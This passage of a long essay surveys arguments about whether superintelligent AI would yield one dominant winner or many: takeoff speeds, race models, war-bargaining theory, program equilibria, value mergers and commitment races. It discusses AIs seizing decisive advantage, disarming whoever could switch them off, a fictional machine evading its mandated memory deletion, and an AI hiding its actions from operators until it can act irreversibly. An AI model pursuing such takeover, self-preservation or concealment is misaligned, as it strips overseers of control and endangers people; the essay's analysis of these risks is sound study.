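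The historical trend is uneven. The United Nations had 51 members when it began and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. Bostrom's more specific argument, which does not depend on the trend, is that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop others from catching up in the technologies that matter to its security. It could then use the same technologies to prevent challenges from within, and its control might last indefinitely.

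### Historical lags and the speed of takeoff

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked how large such a lead was likely to be. He looked at past races for strategic technologies and found that the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. The dates of some Cold War firsts illustrate this range.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
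| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

Soviet spies inside the American project shortened the first of these lags, which supports Hanson's point about leaks. A follower in AI could in principle copy the leader's code as well as its ideas. One reader in Grace's group wondered why a government that had stolen the code would not simply run it. Another replied that the thief might be slow to accept that the rival's approach was better, or might have the wrong hardware.

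Bostrom then compared the lag with the length of the takeoff. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or more. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had started, so he expected one winner. In a slow one, several projects would probably be taking off at once. They would have time to copy each other, governments would have time to step in, and no project would be likely to get far enough ahead to become the only winner. A moderate takeoff could end with one winner or several.

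The historical lags show why the moderate case is so uncertain. If a takeoff lasts eighteen months, a follower with the four-month lag of the satellite race starts 14 months before the leader finishes, while one with the 49-month lag of the atomic bomb starts 31 months after.

Bostrom noted that if a takeoff accelerates, a project slightly behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence, as happens in the *k* = 2 column above. Grace raised a difficulty involving Bostrom's "crossover", the point at which the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than the outside world does. Before that point, most of the leader's progress comes from outside, so the outside world is presumably improving about as fast.

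Christiano made a more basic objection in a guest contribution to the same summary. He argued that small groups usually sell a new technology because it is worth more when many people use it, and that a group that keeps one to itself will usually do further research more slowly than everyone else. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then it would have only a modest share of world output. With a thousandfold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A reader answered that a project wouldn't need to match the whole economy if it could defeat the armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that the world would be better prepared for an attack by the time human-level AI seemed close. He still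 accepted that a very fast and surprising jump could be decisive. Much of his and Kokotajlo's later argument concerns what happens without such a jump.

### Whether the winner would use its advantage

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it expected to be outvoted in that body. Bostrom asked whether an AI would show the same restraint as the United States, and gave several reasons to think it would not.

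The first is about attitudes to risk. Imagine an agent that controls a quarter of the world's resources and can gamble them on controlling everything. If it values resources in direct proportion to their quantity, it should gamble whenever its chance of success is above 25%. If it values them by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less, it should gamble only when that chance is above 50%. Most people and governments are at least that cautious when their survival is at stake, but an AI that wanted as much as possible of something would have no such reason to hold back.

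Bostrom also argues that a president planning a conquest needs generals who will carry it out and not overthrow him afterward, while an AI could rely on copies that share its goals. American leaders also faced voters, moral objections and doubt about whether an attack would succeed. An AI might have no moral objections and might estimate its chances more accurately.

The comparison would be more informative if the United States had clearly held a decisive strategic advantage, but historians and Grace's readers have reason to doubt that it did. If it could not have won, its restraint needs little explanation. An AI's goals may also be limited. An AI built to run a railway safely would gain little from controlling a second continent, although it might still have reason to disarm anyone who could switch it off.

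### If nobody wins at first

In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what happens if no project gains a decisive advantage and the world fills with capable machines. He starts from the fact that anybody can copy software. An employer who wants another engineer can copy the best one available in minutes instead of finding or training one. As long as copies earn more than they cost to run, people will make more of them, so wages fall towards the price of hardware and electricity. If running a copy costs fifty cents an hour, a human cannot earn much more than that for the same work.

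Bostrom compared human workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million in the early 1950s, after cars and tractors became cheaper. People have an advantage over horses because they can own things. In a very fast-growing economy, even a small shareholder might become rich if the machines or their owners continued to respect her property. Someone with no savings would depend on charity or the state.

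The digital workers might not fare well either. If employers can copy any mind, they will choose those that produce the most and ask for the least, and may delete a copy when its task is done. Bostrom worried that competition could eventually remove everything that makes a mind worth having, including consciousness, if a simpler program did the job more cheaply. The outcome would be multipolar, but there might be nobody left to benefit from it. His argument assumes that no government or agreement limits copying, and a power able to impose such a limit everywhere would be close to a singleton.

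Bostrom also thought a multipolar world might turn into a singleton later. A second breakthrough could give one party the decisive advantage that nobody gained from the first. Large groups of copies with the same goals could grow past the size at which disloyalty hampers human firms and armies. Or the powers could unite by treaty, if they found a way to enforce it. *Paths to singleton* mentions that a weaker AI specialised in conflict might upset the balance by seizing the resources of a stronger one that had devoted little to defence.

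If a multipolar world can become a singleton and a singleton never breaks up, a singleton becomes more likely over time. With a 1% chance of collapsing into a singleton each year, a multipolar world has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred years. But the yearly chance may not stay the same. It would fall if defence came to take fewer resources than attack, or if the powers became better at watching each other, and the world might then stay multipolar for as long as anyone could plan for.

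### A race for one prize

Vinge had said that competition would favour the less safe machine. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this idea as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The model assumes that only the first one matters, so it cannot be used to predict whether there will be a single winner, but it can show how people might behave if they expect one.

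Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more to winning than reducing safety does.

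Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. The cost is an added risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, or *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

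$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that is more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if all capabilities are public. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = ½ | 5 teams, *e* = ½ |
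|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Ignorance is safest because teams have more reason to cut corners when they know that they are weak or that a rival is close. According to the paper's abstract, danger rises the more the teams know, but its results include exceptions. With two teams, *μ* = ½ and *e* = ½, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. More teams can also make the race safer. When *μ* = 5, *e* = ½ and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

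In the public case, a leader can use its lead to be careful. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ in capability and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to accept a safety level of *s* − Δ. It will not do so if it would rather let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose *s* = Δ/*e*, up to full safety, without losing the race. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 when *e* = 1 and 0.6 when *e* = 0.5.

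In this model, a larger lead makes the world safer, provided that the leader's AI is the one that determines the outcome for everyone. Adding teams shrinks the lead. The average gap between the top two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. The model doesn't allow teams to agree to slow down together or to keep testing after the race is won, though real teams might do either.

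## How unequal machines might bargain, merge or surrender, 1995–2019

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the teams never negotiate. In Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a machine starts negotiating milliseconds after it wakes. Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the story in the early 2010s and reposted it in 2017.

### Surrendering to a stranger

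The machine, 9-tsiak, wakes more than two billion years ago near the centre of a galaxy. A dying civilisation has built it to maximise a quantity called A. It reasons as follows.

1. The universe is nearly 13 billion years old, so 9-tsiak is almost certainly not the first superintelligence.
2. A machine even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead in resources and processing power.
3. The older machine would probably have different goals and destroy 9-tsiak as a nuisance.
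4. 9-tsiak can't win, but in a few thousand years it could build weapons terrible enough to make victory expensive. The older machine would then concede something to avoid them.
5. If 9-tsiak is going to negotiate a surrender eventually, it may as well do so now. It doesn't know where the older machine is, so it simulates one in a sealed-off part of its own mind and bargains with that.

The second step is doubtful. Jules, one of Alexander's readers, suggested that a new superintelligence would improve very quickly at first and then grow only as fast as it could reach new stars. If two machines have the same technology and spread at nearly the speed of light from different places, one with a year's head start will hold only about 0.3% more space after a thousand years. Its position among the stars would matter much more than its age. The first step also has a gap, because an older machine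 may exist without being close enough to reach 9-tsiak.

Step five is an example of acausal bargaining, in which two sides reach a deal without communicating because each predicts or simulates the other's choice. Alexander explained the idea in *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay published on April Fools' Day 2018. In his example, two players sit in separate rooms, each with a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One thinks of an offer. The other sees the offer in the simulation and thinks "I agree", and the first player sees that agreement in the other simulation. They don't need to trust each other, because each can check what the other will do.

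In the story, 9-tsiak and the simulated Older Brother agree on these terms:

- A stronger machine will protect a weaker one's goals where this isn't too inconvenient. It can do this through a value merger, in which both adopt an average of their goals, or by leaving the weaker machine its own star system.
- No machine will destroy a civilisation that might one day build a superintelligence.
- No machine will let such a civilisation see any trace of it, so that its development stays undisturbed.

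The story then jumps to 2114, when a man asks the superintelligence that looks after humanity why no aliens ever colonised the Earth. It replies that it stopped them, although people built it only sixty years earlier. Older machines had left the Earth alone because of a bargain they made with it before it existed.

### Why the stronger machine would keep the bargain

Older Brother argues that it, too, once woke up without knowing whether it was the oldest. If civilisations at two stars a thousand light years apart are each about to build a superintelligence, neither machine can tell when it wakes whether the other is already on its way. A deal guarantees each machine about half, instead of a roughly 50% chance of getting everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing.

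As with Bostrom's gambling agent, whether the deal is an improvement depends on how the machine values resources. A machine that values them by their square root prefers the deal, while one that values them in direct proportion to their quantity is indifferent. Another reader, aphyer, pointed out that the second machine would rather have a 50.001% chance of the whole universe than half of it for certain. That is correct if fighting uses up and destroys nothing, but a real war would damage the universe that the winner takes over.

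A more serious problem arises when the machines meet and find out which is stronger. The stronger one has already survived the danger that made the deal attractive, so it seems to have no reason to keep its side. *The Hour I First Believed* discusses a puzzle with the same structure. God tosses a coin. On tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $5. Being the kind of person who pays was worth about $500,000 on average before the toss, but paying now only makes you $5 poorer.

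A machine that can rewrite itself could solve this by changing itself before the toss so that it will pay. For 9-tsiak and its rivals, that means committing to the pact before they look for stronger machines, because one that looks first and finds none has no selfish reason to join.

The weaker machine must also predict the stronger one correctly. A machine a few milliseconds old, facing one that has been thinking for billions of years, only has to work out what the older one decided in its own first milliseconds, when it was in much the same position. This is easier than simulating billions of years of thought, but still difficult if aliens designed the older machine quite differently.

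Fear of an even older machine might also lead the stronger machine to keep the pact. Suppose it holds 100 star systems and could break the pact to seize one more. If an older machine would destroy it for doing so, a 1% chance that such a machine exists is enough to cancel the gain. But that chance falls as the stronger machine explores without finding one. The oldest machine, whose good behaviour matters most, has nothing to fear.

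The promise to spare young civilisations, which humans depend on, has the least support. Older Brother threatens to destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared Older Brother's creators. A reader, Loquat, objected that if a machine's creators are killed before they build it, it will never exist to carry out the threat. Any other machine that enforced the rule would have to start a dangerous war for the benefit of future competitors. Loquat thought existing machines would do better to make peace with each other and conquer everyone else, much as established firms may collude to keep new ones out of a market.

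### A first machine with its hands tied

The machines in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) make no such pact. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, builds the Machine for the American government to predict terrorist attacks from surveillance data. It starts several years ahead of its eventual rival, Samaritan, but Finch deliberately wastes much of that lead. He makes the Machine give people little more than a social security number to investigate, and has it delete its memories every night. The Machine gets around the deletion by inventing a businessman who hires people to type its memories back in each day.

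The Machine also has a chance to stop Samaritan before it starts. When a congressman is about to help Samaritan's owners get access to government surveillance feeds, the Machine directs Finch's team to kill him. Finch refuses, and Samaritan goes online with far fewer restrictions and more hardware than the Machine. It soon overtakes the Machine, which survives by hiding. The two talk once through human intermediaries but agree on nothing. Samaritan then hunts the Machine through the electricity grid until what remains of it fits in a briefcase.

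The Machine has little to offer Samaritan except its own disappearance, and Samaritan expects to get that by force. The Machine also can't threaten much damage, because Finch has taught it to care about the people who would suffer. Finch eventually releases a computer virus that attacks both machines, and a surviving copy of the Machine beats a copy of Samaritan on a satellite. Threatening to release the virus might have helped in bargaining, but Finch uses it only after he has given up on coexistence.

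The series portrays the years before a rival appears more realistically than Alexander's story does, because the first machine has owners who limit what it can do with its lead. But the plot required an underdog, and a less scrupulous programmer than Finch would have stopped the rival in the third season.

### What each side would take instead of war

Samaritan's refusal to bargain is harder to explain than it seems. War harms even the winner, so there should be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked what could stop two rational opponents from finding that deal.

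Suppose two machines are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, the stronger wins everything with probability 0.7, and the war costs each side 0.1. For the stronger machine, war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it will refuse any smaller share. For the weaker, war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it will refuse any deal that gives its rival more than 0.8. Both prefer any deal that gives the stronger machine between 0.6 and 0.8. This is the bargaining range. In general, if the stronger side wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*₁ for the stronger and *c*₂ for the weaker, the range is

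$$p - c_1 \;<\; \text{stronger side's share} \;<\; p + c_2.$$

The width of the range equals the total amount the two sides would lose by fighting. Inequality moves the range but doesn't close it. If the stronger machine had a 99% chance of winning, it would still be better off leaving its rival a small share of the prize than losing 0.1 in a war to take it all. But a machine so superior that it would lose almost nothing in conquest need offer only a tiny share, or nothing if its rival has nothing to gain from resisting.

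The weaker machine can improve its terms by increasing the losses its rival would suffer in conquering it, which is why 9-tsiak thinks of superweapons. If it could raise those losses from 0.1 to 0.5, the stronger machine would accept as little as 0.2. Luke Perrin, another of Alexander's readers, wrote that if each machine could ruin nearly all of the other's stars, they might split everything equally despite their different strengths. He thought a weaker machine that could burn only its own stars would have much less leverage, and one that could destroy nothing could only use what it had until its rival took it.

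Fearon assumed that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, that the prize can be divided, and that both sides know there is only one true probability of victory. Machines might violate any of these assumptions. A machine that preferred a gamble to getting its average result for certain might turn down every fixed share. If the prize is control of the whole world, it may be impossible to divide.

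In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a deal still exists in both cases. He treats war as a lottery that uses up resources. The two sides could instead hold a lottery with the same odds without fighting. In the example, the stronger machine would get the whole prize with probability 0.7 and the weaker with probability 0.3. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

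Disagreement about the odds can also prevent a deal. In the example, the bargaining range disappears if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.2. If the stronger machine thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the weaker thinks it has 40%, they demand at least 0.8 and 0.3, a total of 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide. *The Hour I First Believed* suggests that superintelligences would avoid this, because both could predict who would win and fighting would be redundant.

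Prediction requires information, and each side has reasons to hide it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. The Russians were confident of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a better plan than the Russians realised. Japan could not correct their mistake, because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining the plan would have helped them defeat it. A machine that has found a flaw in its rival's software faces the same problem, because if it proves its strength by describing the flaw, the rival will repair it.

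### When the stronger side is still growing

Even two machines that agree about the odds may go to war if the odds are about to change. Suppose both know that the stronger machine's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95. After the rise, war will be worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the stronger machine, so it will leave its rival at most 0.15. The weaker machine can get 0.2 by fighting now, so it attacks.

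The two machines face a commitment problem. Both would be better off if the stronger one promised to keep a 70–30 split forever, but it will later gain by breaking that promise and has no way to bind itself. Fearon stressed that the declining side may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army for this reason, although Fearon doubted that the worry caused the war by itself.

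Powell found a condition that covers many such cases. War follows when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here that means

$$\underbrace{0.85 - 0.60}_{\text{shift in power}} = 0.25 \;>\; \underbrace{1 - (0.60 + 0.20)}_{\text{saved by not fighting}} = 0.20.$$

A rise to 0.9 would leave room for peace, but anything more would not.

The growing machine could try to prevent a war by giving its rival everything until the shift occurs. Whether this works depends on the fraction of the total value, *w*, that falls in that period. The rival gets *w* + 0.15(1 − *w*), which reaches 0.2 when *w* is about 6%. Two states disputing a province's taxes might reach that level, but machines that expect to divide the next billion years can't, because the few months before one of them pulls ahead hold a negligible share of the total value.

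A fast takeoff is the kind of large and sudden shift that worried Powell. If a machine's chance of victory equals its share of the two machines' combined capability, a machine with a three-month lead has a 70% chance when capability doubles every two and a half months, and a 95% chance when it doubles every three weeks. A follower that expected such a speedup would have a reason to strike early, even if the leader had threatened nobody.

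The same logic is a problem for 9-tsiak, which tells Older Brother that it will spend thousands of years building terrible weapons. An older machine that believed this would have every reason to destroy it immediately. The Machine in *Person of Interest* is in the older machine's position when it asks for the congressman's death, because Samaritan will soon be more powerful and the Machine could not rely on any promise Samaritan made beforehand.

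A large advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the stronger machine wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if its rival does. It then needs a share of at least 0.75 to accept peace, while its rival will concede at most 0.65. Powell counts this as another shift in power, because a machine that bargains instead of attacking gives the other a chance to attack first.

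Better information doesn't help here. Powell noted that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. Likewise, two superintelligences that understood each other perfectly might conclude that no promise between them would last.

One remedy is for the growing side to limit its own strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, so that nobody would attack to restore the balance. In the example, the stronger machine could give away enough hardware to keep its chance of winning at 0.9. It would lose some future power but avoid a war.

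Powell pointed out that a state may also prefer war if deterring its rival forever takes more resources than trying to eliminate it. A machine that gets 0.7 of the prize but has to spend more than 0.1 on defence would be better off fighting. This matters more to machines than to governments, because a machine may expect to have to defend itself for a very long time. The machine would do better still with an agreement so secure that neither side needed weapons.

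### Programs that read each other

States can't commit themselves because nobody can see inside a government or stop it from reversing a decision. One program, however, can read another's code. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players who meet once and choose separately will therefore both defect.

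The players could instead submit programs that see each other's code before choosing. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a solution by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting something else, since any change makes the other program defect. The gunslingers could do the same if each handed his gun to a program that held its fire only when facing an exact copy of itself.

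The arrangement is fragile because the copies must match exactly. If one programmer adds a blank line, two peaceful programs will attack each other. Machines from different laboratories, let alone different planets, are unlikely to write identical code by chance.

A more tolerant program, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even if their programmers wrote them in different styles. This isn't obvious, because each one's decision seems to depend on the other's, but it follows from a theorem of mathematical logic. Martin Löb showed that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true.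 By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

Proofs can be very long, and Oesterheld suggested a simpler program. It cooperates outright with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright and all the others copy it. At 5%, this takes about 20 levels on average. A program that always defects can exploit it only 5% of the time. The method is also one way to end the infinite regress in acausal bargaining, where each side has to simulate a mind that is simulating it.

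These results show which outcomes can be stable, and there are often many. Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. For the two machines in the example, every split in the bargaining range could be stable, so reading code may solve the commitment problem without settling whether the stronger machine gets 0.61 or 0.79. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) shows that programs that only simulate each other cannot sustain all of these outcomes unless they share a source of randomness, such as a coin toss that both can see.

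A much stronger machine might also understand its rival's code completely, while the rival could not interpret the billions of numbers that make up the stronger machine. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the stronger machine could write a simple program to control its weapons, prove that the program will keep the treaty, and give the weaker machine the proof to check.

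The proof would cover only the program shown to the weaker machine. A cheating machine could run different code on its real hardware, or keep a second copy of itself on another continent. To rule this out, each side would need to inspect the other's chips, factories and power supplies. Some of this is ordinary arms control. But a machine that let its rival inspect everything would also reveal where it could be attacked.

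### Merging two goals into one

A value merger goes further than a treaty because it leaves no separate parties to break the agreement. In *The Hour I First Believed*, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. When the two AIs meet, both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They replace themselves with a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

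Alexander gives several reasons to prefer a merger to war. In a war, either machine might lose everything, and both would divert resources from their goals to weapons. The winner might be too weak to resist a third machine, and the loser might do something desperate, such as destroying the universe. Most of these reasons apply to any peace treaty, but a merger also ends the need to guard a border.

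Merging can also produce more of both goods. Suppose there are two planets, each with 100 units of material. A unit from the first makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit from the second makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. If the machines divide each planet 60–40 in favor of the one that makes paperclips, they make 180 paperclips and 120 thumbtacks. A single successor could use the first planet for paperclips and the second for thumbtacks and make 200 of each. Two separate machines could get the same result by trading, but they would have to keep trusting each other.

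The successor's goal needs careful wording. The obvious choice is a weighted sum, with 0.6 points for each paperclip and 0.4 for each thumbtack. If a unit of material makes one of either, however, the successor would use all of it for paperclips, because they score more. The thumbtack AI would have signed away everything in return for a weight of 0.4. One way to get a 60–40 mix is to multiply instead:

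$$\text{score} = (\text{paperclips})^{0.6} \times (\text{thumbtacks})^{0.4}.$$

The score is now zero if there are no thumbtacks and highest when 60% of the material becomes paperclips. A weaker party to a merger should therefore look at the whole formula, not just its own weight in it.

The machines also have to roughly agree on the odds of winning a war. If each thinks it would win with probability 60%, each wants a weight of 0.6. If each would lose 0.1 by fighting, they could still settle on equal weights, but with smaller losses they couldn't. The merger must then happen on both sides at once, because a machine that deletes itself first can't make its rival follow. The Consensus-1 treaty in *AI 2027* later tries to solve this by having both sides build new hardware for the successor.

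Colossus and Guardian avoid these difficulties because their goals are nearly the same. Wintermute and Neuromancer come closer to a real merger, since Neuromancer has something to lose. Gibson never says how much weight Neuromancer's wishes get.

Alexander then extended the idea, half joking, to every universe that could exist. Superintelligences everywhere would work out what the others wanted and merge into one being that served all of them. They might even give weaker members more than their strength would get them, since any of them could have been weak. This reasoning is the same as in the $5 puzzle and has the same flaw. By the time a machine is strong enough to contribute much, it may already know that it isn't one of the weak ones. The argument also works only if each machine correctly guesses what minds exist in universes it can never observe.

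### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that the ability to make binding promises, described so far as a way to prevent war, could also cause it. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other now has to swerve, but if both do this at the same time, both die.

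Kokotajlo considered agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He called them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless they worry about their reputation. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before the other.

The two machines from the bargaining example are in this position. Suppose they settle in the middle of the range if neither commits, with 0.7 for the stronger and 0.3 for the weaker. But the stronger could commit to accepting no less than 0.79, leaving its rival 0.21, slightly better than war. The weaker machine could likewise commit to accepting no less than 0.39. The table lists the stronger machine's result first.

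| | Weaker waits | Weaker commits to 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger waits** | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| **Stronger commits to 0.79** | 0.79 and 0.21 | War: 0.60 and 0.20 |

A machine that commits gains 0.09 if the other waits and loses only 0.01 if the other commits too. If one machine is certain to commit, the other should give way. But if neither knows what the other will do, the only stable pattern is for each to commit with probability 90%, which leads to war 81% of the time. The chance of war falls to 25% if they consider committing only to the less greedy demands of 0.75 and 0.35. In both cases the machines have no commitment problem of Powell's kind, and a peaceful deal is available throughout.

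Kokotajlo added that a machine counts as committing first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. A machine that predicts its rivals well may discover their commitments while it is still thinking, and then find that its best response is to give way. A cruder machine that committed without thinking would have won. A lead in intelligence may therefore be a handicap, which makes this an unusual kind of first-mover advantage.

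It also makes 9-tsiak's bargain look worse. Alexander's pact works only if machines bind themselves before they know how strong they are, and a machine that commits so early may commit to the wrong thing. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. Both consider it bullying to demand more than a fair share, but one defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which are both standard definitions. When the AIs meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

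The disagreement could be very small. Suppose one AI values resources by their square root and the other in direct proportion, and neither gets anything without a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two AIs' gains, which gives the first AI one third of the resources. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, which gives the first about 38% of the resources. If the first AI insists on 38% and the second on two thirds, their demands add up to about 105%, so they would be fighting over about 5% of the resources.

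The obvious objection is that a superintelligence would see the danger coming. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early pushes a machine to decide before it has become wise, so it may be less sensible at that moment than the people who worry about the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answered that people can't rewrite themselves to make a threat irrevocable, and they usually have a reputation to protect among many others of similar strength. He mentioned a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and who was fortunate to have no way of committing to the threat.

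Kokotajlo hoped that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many other bad arguments that it would be harmless, but he didn't want to rely on this. He wasn't certain that the problem was large, and wrote that he held his claims weakly.

The 2025 reply *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is less confident than its title. It first proposed that a machine avoid simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment, so that the rival's threats could not influence it. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. The original proposal has an obvious weakness in any case, because two machines that both follow it could make conflicting commitments that neither can withdraw.

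Preventing small overlaps from causing large wars would still be valuable. Yudkowsky, who is more optimistic than Kokotajlo that a solution exists, has proposed that an agent should refuse unfair offers just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. In the example of the two fairness rules, the first AI thinks its rival deserves 62% of the resources, but the rival demands 67%. If the first AI accepts with a probability just under 93%, the rival expects slightly less than 62% on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more. The chance of conflict falls from 100% to about 7%. The rule helps little when the machines' ideas of fairness are far apart. If the rival demanded everything, the first AI would have to refuse at least 38% of the time.

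A waiting period could also help. Each machine would announce a commitment, learn what the other had announced, and only then decide whether to make its own commitment binding. But a machine that skipped the waiting period could still force a rival that waited to give way, so both would need to adopt the rule before either could gain by breaking it.

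## Whether gradual progress rules out a single winner, 2018–2021

Christiano had accepted that a sudden jump in AI could be decisive, but in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* he argued that such a jump is unlikely. The essay revived the gradualist side of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, and other people soon concluded from it that if progress is gradual, nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

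### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. He also argues that an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would change the world almost as much. The first superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still thought there was about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

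Christiano called his scenario a "slow takeoff", which confused many people. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says readers take the phrase to mean that powerful AI is further away, which Christiano did not claim. "Continuous" is clearer. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates progress that jumps from progress that is smooth but very fast, because writers often confuse the two. The difference affects how many winners there could be. If the doubling time of AI capability fell smoothly from four years to one year and then to one month, progress would never jump, but a three-month lead would eventually make the leader 8 times as capable as its rival.

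Christiano's case rests partly on the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of past progress arrive at once. If the best chess program usually gained 50 rating points a year and a new one gained 500, that would be a ten-year jump. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare and knows of no convincing argument that AI will be different, though it treats the question as open. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which is awkward because they are also the usual precedent for a technology that might let one country dominate the others.

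When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky disputed its second step. He argued that a system built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, let alone 95% of its effect on the world. He returned to the example of chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but have not built spaceships. Christiano had already answered that evolution was not selecting apes for their usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replied that a few genetic changes still turned an ape's brain into one that could master nuclear physics, so small changes in design can produce very large gains in ability, whatever the designer is aiming for.

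Yudkowsky also argued that smooth progress can lead to abrupt changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything might appear only two hours later and would have no such reason. In a race, a small lead could be decisive if it let one AI cross such a threshold and do something irreversible before its rival crossed it. He also doubted that weaker AI would have transformed the world by then, because he thought regulation would hold it back, much as a vaccine that takes a day to design still takes many months to reach patients.

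### Thirty years compressed into three

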